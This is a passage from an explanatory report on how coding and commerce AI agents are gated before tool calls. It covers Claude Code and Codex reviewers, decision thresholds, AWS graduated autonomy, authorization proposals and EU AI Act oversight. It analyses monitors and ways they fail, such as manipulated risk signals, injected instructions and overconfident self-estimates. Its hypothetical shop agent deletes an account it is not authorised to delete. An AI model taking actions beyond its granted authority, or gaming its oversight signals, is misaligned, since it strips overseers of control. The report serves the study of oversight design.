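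Even if real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 41% of them, less than half the share that auto mode stops. The study is good evidence that routine clicking provides little protection, but much weaker evidence about how well an expert would do by reading a few important commands closely.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the manual approval rate of harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

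Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice makes sense if users save their attention for those changes. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A developer can get a similar result in auto mode by writing an ask rule for deployments. But the resulting prompt helps only if the developer reads the command, and even the testers' early rate was only 17%.

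### What Codex and Claude Code show

When OpenAI first used a model to assess risk in Codex, the assessment informed users, who still decided whether to approve an action. In October 2025, *codex-app-server* (2025) recorded an experimental feature that added a summary and a risk assessment to the approval prompt. If the model took longer than five seconds, the user got the ordinary prompt.

When OpenAI later let a model make the decision, it called the feature Smart Approvals and the reviewer a "guardian". OpenAI's *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* defines the data that other software could read about each review, including an optional `riskScore` number. The fields had apparently changed by April 2026, according to Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*.

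| Field | OpenAI's original definition | Vaughan's later description |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | In progress, approved, denied or aborted | The same |
| `riskScore` | Optional whole number | Not listed |
| `riskLevel` | Low, medium or high | Low, medium, high or critical |
| `userAuthorization` | Not listed | Unknown, low, medium or high |
| `rationale` | Optional text | Optional text |

OpenAI's user documentation doesn't show whether the number is gone. The 21 April 2026 version of *Codex App Server* describes the fields for manual approvals but none for automatic reviews. Vaughan cites OpenAI's code repository for the new list, so the change is probably real, but OpenAI had marked these fields as unstable and may have changed them again. A developer can check by running `codex app-server generate-json-schema --out ./schemas`, which writes out the definitions for the installed version.

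The `userAuthorization` field is a useful addition because it separates permission from danger, which a single number would combine. If the shop's developer asks Codex to delete the old customer database, the reviewer could rate both the risk and the authorisation as high. If Codex decides on the deletion by itself, the risk is the same but the authorisation is low.

Codex also saves transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer, in the folder `~/.codex/sessions`.

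Claude Code shows less about each decision. After a denial, the user sees a notice that usually includes the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The `/permissions` screen lists recently denied actions and lets the user approve a retry. Developers can log denials with a `PermissionDenied` hook, which is code that receives the exact input of each denied call. Anthropic lists no risk level or score in any of these places. The fast stage must compute a probability for its "yes" or "no", as any language model does for a token, but the documented notices and logs don't include it.

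### Why "high risk" isn't a probability

A "high risk" rating doesn't refer to a specific event, unlike a calibrated probability, which can be checked by counting outcomes (see "Does the available confidence track whether the answer is right?"). The rating can combine how likely damage is with how bad it would be, and an action can be high on one and low on the other.

Suppose one command has a 50% chance of deleting a temporary file that would cost $10 to recreate, and another has a 1% chance of wiping the shop's order database, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is $5 for the first and $1,000 for the second, so a sensible reviewer would rate the second as riskier, although it is 50 times less likely to cause damage.

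The old `riskScore` had the same problem, even though it was a number. OpenAI defined it as an eight-bit whole number, which allows values from 0 to 255, but the definition didn't specify what event it measured. A developer who received a score of 80 couldn't assume it meant an 80% chance of harm.

The shop could try to learn what the labels mean by recording what happens after each action. If 4 of 400 actions rated "medium" caused damage, the damage rate for that label would be 1% for the shop's own work. This method fails for "high" ratings because the reviewer denies many of those actions, and nobody sees what they would have done. The few that run are unusual, since the reviewer approved them for some reason, such as an explicit request. To measure the denied actions, the shop would have to run them on a disposable copy of its systems or have experts judge them one by one.

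## Should permission to act depend on a confidence score?

A confidence score can help decide whether an authorised action should run without a person checking it, but it can't show that the action is authorised. The relevant score measures confidence that the action is the right one, for example that order 123 is the order the customer wants to cancel.

The case for using a score is that it saves people's attention. Shop staff who have to approve hundreds of cancellations a day will soon stop reading them. With a reliable probability for each cancellation, the shop could let the routine ones run and show staff only the doubtful ones.

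### When is an action worth the risk?

Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *B* the benefit if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Acting is better on average than doing nothing when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Expanding the right side gives *pB* > *L* − *pL*, so *p*(*B* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose an automatic cancellation saves the shop $1 of staff time, while cancelling the wrong order costs $99 (invented figures). The threshold is 99/100, or 99%. At 95% confidence, acting would lose the shop an average of $4 per action (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $99). If a mistake cost only $1, the threshold would be 50%. The shop therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of action.

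The shop can also pay *c* for a person to check the action. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the three choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Average value | Best when | With *c* = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | *p* < *c*/*B* | Below 20% |
| Ask a person | *pB* − *c* | *p* is between the two limits | 20% to 99.8% |
| Act without asking | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* | *p* > 1 − *c*/*L* | Above 99.8% |

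*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same upper limit for an agent that must either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a human. It also proves that any systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. An overconfident agent makes damaging mistakes, and an underconfident one wastes the reviewer's time.

A limit of 99.8% is hard to verify. The shop would need about 1,500 actions in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 0.2%.

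Real reviewers also miss things. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong actions, the value of asking falls to *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* − *c*. With *r* at 90%, asking is the best choice only when *p* is between about 93% and 99.8%. With *r* at 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped, asking is never the best choice. The shop then does better to drop the action when *p* is below 99% and to let it run when *p* is above 99%.

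*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends actions at or above a threshold to a person for review. In the model, the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests pile up. A lower threshold therefore sends more risky actions for review but makes the reviewer worse at judging them, so the best threshold depends on the reviewer's workload.

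Errors can also build on one another when an agent works from its own unreviewed output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the average cost per action as

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *h* is the expected harm from one such action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If *β* is zero, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. If errors spread and *h* is below *c*, the lowest cost is at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or at full autonomy if that formula gives more than 1. In the paper's examples, a low-stakes agent should take 78% of its actions without review, and an agent whose expected harm is 80% of the review cost only 8%. If the harm exceeds the review cost, a person should review every action.

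### Where the calculation fails

The rule needs a calibrated probability, and agents' forecasts of their own success are usually much too high (see "Does the available confidence track whether the answer is right?"). An agent that succeeds 22% of the time but always predicts 77% would pass a 75% threshold on every attempt. The estimate also has to be available before the action runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than standard reviews afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant.

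Losses are hard to price. If a wrong cancellation might cost either $99 or $999, the threshold could be 99% or 99.9%, a tenfold difference in the tolerable error rate. The rule also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same person. The shop saves the $1, but the customer whose birthday present never arrives bears part of the loss.

A developer can add fixed conditions to a confidence threshold instead of estimating how bad the worst outcomes would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so the agent must ask before taking an irreversible action, however confident it is.

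The most serious objection is that confidence doesn't give an agent authority to act. Suppose only the shop's privacy team may delete accounts, and a marketing employee asks the shop's agent to remove a customer's duplicate account. The agent compares the records and is 99.9% sure that account 4471 is the duplicate. With the earlier figures for *B* and *L*, the threshold is 99%, so under the rule the agent should delete the account. But even complete certainty about which account is the duplicate wouldn't give the employee or the agent the right to delete it.

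Confidence that the whole task will succeed, which *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* studies, could make this worse. If deleting the account completes the task, that forbidden step would raise the agent's confidence.

Including the harm of acting without permission in the loss *L*, as someone who favours scores might suggest, would not replace a permission check. To apply the higher loss, the software must already have determined that the action is unauthorised, and at that point it could refuse. For account 4471, estimating the probability that the action is authorised would also be a poor substitute for checking the shop's list of who may delete accounts.

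Confidence estimates are harder to avoid when permission depends on what the user meant by a request such as "clean up the PR". *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses them in such cases, but only to restrict what the agent may do. A fixed policy first denies any forbidden tool, and a high confidence score can't override it. If the classifier has low confidence in its reading of the request, the system asks the user to clarify. Medium confidence allows only a draft or a trial run, and risky actions need explicit confirmation. Immediate execution requires both high confidence and low risk.

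### AWS's two kinds of review

AWS similarly distinguishes an "evaluator pattern" from a "gate pattern" in its advice on what to show human reviewers, *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*.

In the evaluator pattern, the agent makes a recommendation and the reviewer decides whether it is correct. For example, the shop's agent might read a complaint and suggest a $40 refund. The agent's confidence is useful here because a low score suggests the amount may be wrong and deserves a closer look.

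In the gate pattern, the agent proposes a risky action, such as deleting an account, and the reviewer decides whether to allow it. AWS considers the agent's confidence less useful here because the agent "would not have proposed the action if it thought it was wrong". This slightly overstates the case, since an agent can propose an action despite doubts. A better reason is that whatever misled the agent into proposing the action, such as an instruction hidden in a document, may also have made it confident. AWS recommends signals from outside the agent, including policy checks, warnings of manipulation, and tests of whether the action is unusual for that agent.

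For the evaluator pattern, AWS suggests displaying the grounding score from Bedrock Guardrails. This score measures how well the source supports the answer, not the agent's own confidence, so a false answer taken from an outdated page would still score high. AWS tells developers to explain each number in plain language and warns that reviewers may trust a high score too much if nobody explains its limits. It also suggests showing similar past decisions and flagging a confidence score that differs sharply from the average for that kind of operation.

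### Turning a track record into permission

AWS has also published a design in which scores do affect permission, but slowly. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, by three AWS employees, describes an agent that gains access to more tools as its record improves. The system scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance count for 20% each; and efficiency counts for 15%.

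| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, whatever its test results. To move up, it must stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set floor or the system detects an injected instruction. Without the floor, an agent that scored 95 on everything except safety, where it scored 40, would average 84 and qualify as "trusted".

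The agent's stated confidence has only a small effect on its permission to act. The system compares that confidence with the agent's past accuracy and doubles the penalty when the agent fails after being overconfident. Human rejections also cap the agent's safety score, so if operators reject 30% of its proposals, the score can't exceed 70.

This is a better use of scores than deciding whether an action runs by the agent's confidence in it, because the agent can't promote itself by reporting a high number. But 50 actions are too few to show that an agent's error rate is below 1%, as the cancellation example requires. Even 50 in a row without an error are compatible with a rate of nearly 6%. Each agent also has a single score, so the shop's agent could earn its promotion by looking up orders and then use it to delete accounts. The post calls the weights and tiers a starting template and reports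 no trial of them.

Promotion doesn't remove the need for authorisation either. AWS enforces the tiers with Cedar policies in AgentCore. When an agent moves up, the system removes a `forbid` policy, but each call must still match a `permit` policy. So the privacy team could keep its exclusive right to delete accounts after a promotion, provided the policy checks who made the request.

### Should authority come first?

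Several authors argue that a system should decide before an action runs whether that action is allowed. They disagree on whether confidence may influence the decision.

Parwani wants a control layer between the agent's reasoning and its tools. It would check whether the agent may use the system, whether it may perform the operation, whether the values are within limits, and whether current conditions allow the action. Confidence isn't among these checks, though he doesn't argue against using it. His article appeared on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He is a head of product for AI security, so he has a professional interest in demand for such controls.

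In *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, Ciappa proposes "architectural admissibility", a check before execution that is "independent of confidence, intent, or outcome quality". In one of his examples, an agency sends a polite letter denying someone a benefit, but nobody with the legal power to deny it has authorised the letter. Better wording or reasoning wouldn't make the letter lawful. He also compares AI systems to surgeons, who need the hospital's authorisation to perform a procedure, however skilled they are.

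The surgeon comparison supports him only in part. A hospital grants those privileges on evidence of competence, much as AWS's tiers depend on an agent's record, but a surgeon can't extend them during an operation just because she feels sure of herself. Performance can therefore be a good reason to grant authority in advance, but confidence at the moment of acting is a poor reason to exceed it.

Ciappa published the essay himself in January 2026 after submitting it to law journals. It relies on legal and engineering analogies and offers no measurements. The page that hosts it also promotes frameworks for assessing and controlling AI from Samirac Partners, the firm he founded.

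*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a graded check instead of a yes or no. Before an action runs, a policy uses a risk signal to set the required level of oversight, such as acting freely, preparing a draft for a person to confirm, or waiting for a person's authorisation. The system records the risk, the required level and whether the action met it. One failed check raises the requirement immediately, and only a sustained run of successes lowers it again, as in AWS's tiers.

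Zagarella does not specify how to compute the risk signal, so an agent's confidence could be part of it. He warns that anyone who can manipulate the signal can weaken the oversight without triggering a refusal, which is a good reason not to let the agent supply it.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submits to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It isn't an IETF standard, no working group has adopted it, and it expires on 25 February 2027. Zagarella lists the company Violet Shores Pty Ltd as his affiliation and notes in the draft that some methods for scoring risk may be proprietary.

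### Do current products lack such a gate?

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) claims that agents "lack a standard mechanism to enforce per-action authorization before execution". It says that either the model or improvised checks in the application currently decide whether to allow each action.

The second part doesn't fit the products described earlier (see "Which fixed rules and human approvals decide whether a tool call runs?"). AgentCore's policies, Claude Code's deny rules and OpenAI's approvals can all stop a call regardless of what the model writes, and none of them requires a confidence score.

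The word "standard" is easier to defend. AgentCore policies, Claude Code rules and OpenAI's approval functions use different formats, so a company that changes vendors has to rewrite its permissions. Customers may also leave the controls unused. *Before the Tool Call* cites an industry study in which only 37% of organisations had controls that bind an agent to a stated purpose. Among government organisations, 90% lacked them.

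*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that most deployments can't rule out that some permissions depend on the model being truthful about its intentions. They also can't show that they limit harmful combinations of tools. At the shop, one policy might let the agent read customers' addresses and another might let it send email. Each call would pass its own policy check, even if the agent used the two together to email a customer's address to a stranger.

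### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires a way to stop an AI system only if it classifies the system as high-risk. It doesn't require an assistant to display a confidence score for each answer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, businesses that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and the instructions must state the expected level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission's *Article 15* page also requires the instructions to declare accuracy. These figures describe how the system performed in tests, so a recruiter can't tell from a stated accuracy of 94% whether the assessment of a particular applicant is right. A provider could add a score to each answer to make the output easier to interpret, but neither article mentions such a score.

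According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override its output and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. An unexplained percentage could make that tendency worse.

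A stop button interrupts a system that is already running, so it isn't an execution gate. AWS's graduated-autonomy design has an emergency stop that denies all further tool calls, typically within seconds. To meet the "safe state" requirement, a provider would also have to consider calls already in progress, such as a refund that has left the shop's account but doesn't yet appear in the order record.

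The Act comes closer to requiring a gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Whatever the system's confidence score, the business or authority using it can't act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. More generally, *Recital 73*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't themselves create duties.

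These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply. Those standards could still add detail about how to present a system's output.

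An ordinary shop assistant probably isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't require it to have a declared accuracy level or a stop button. The European Commission explains that providers of chatbots and AI agents must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, a separate duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.
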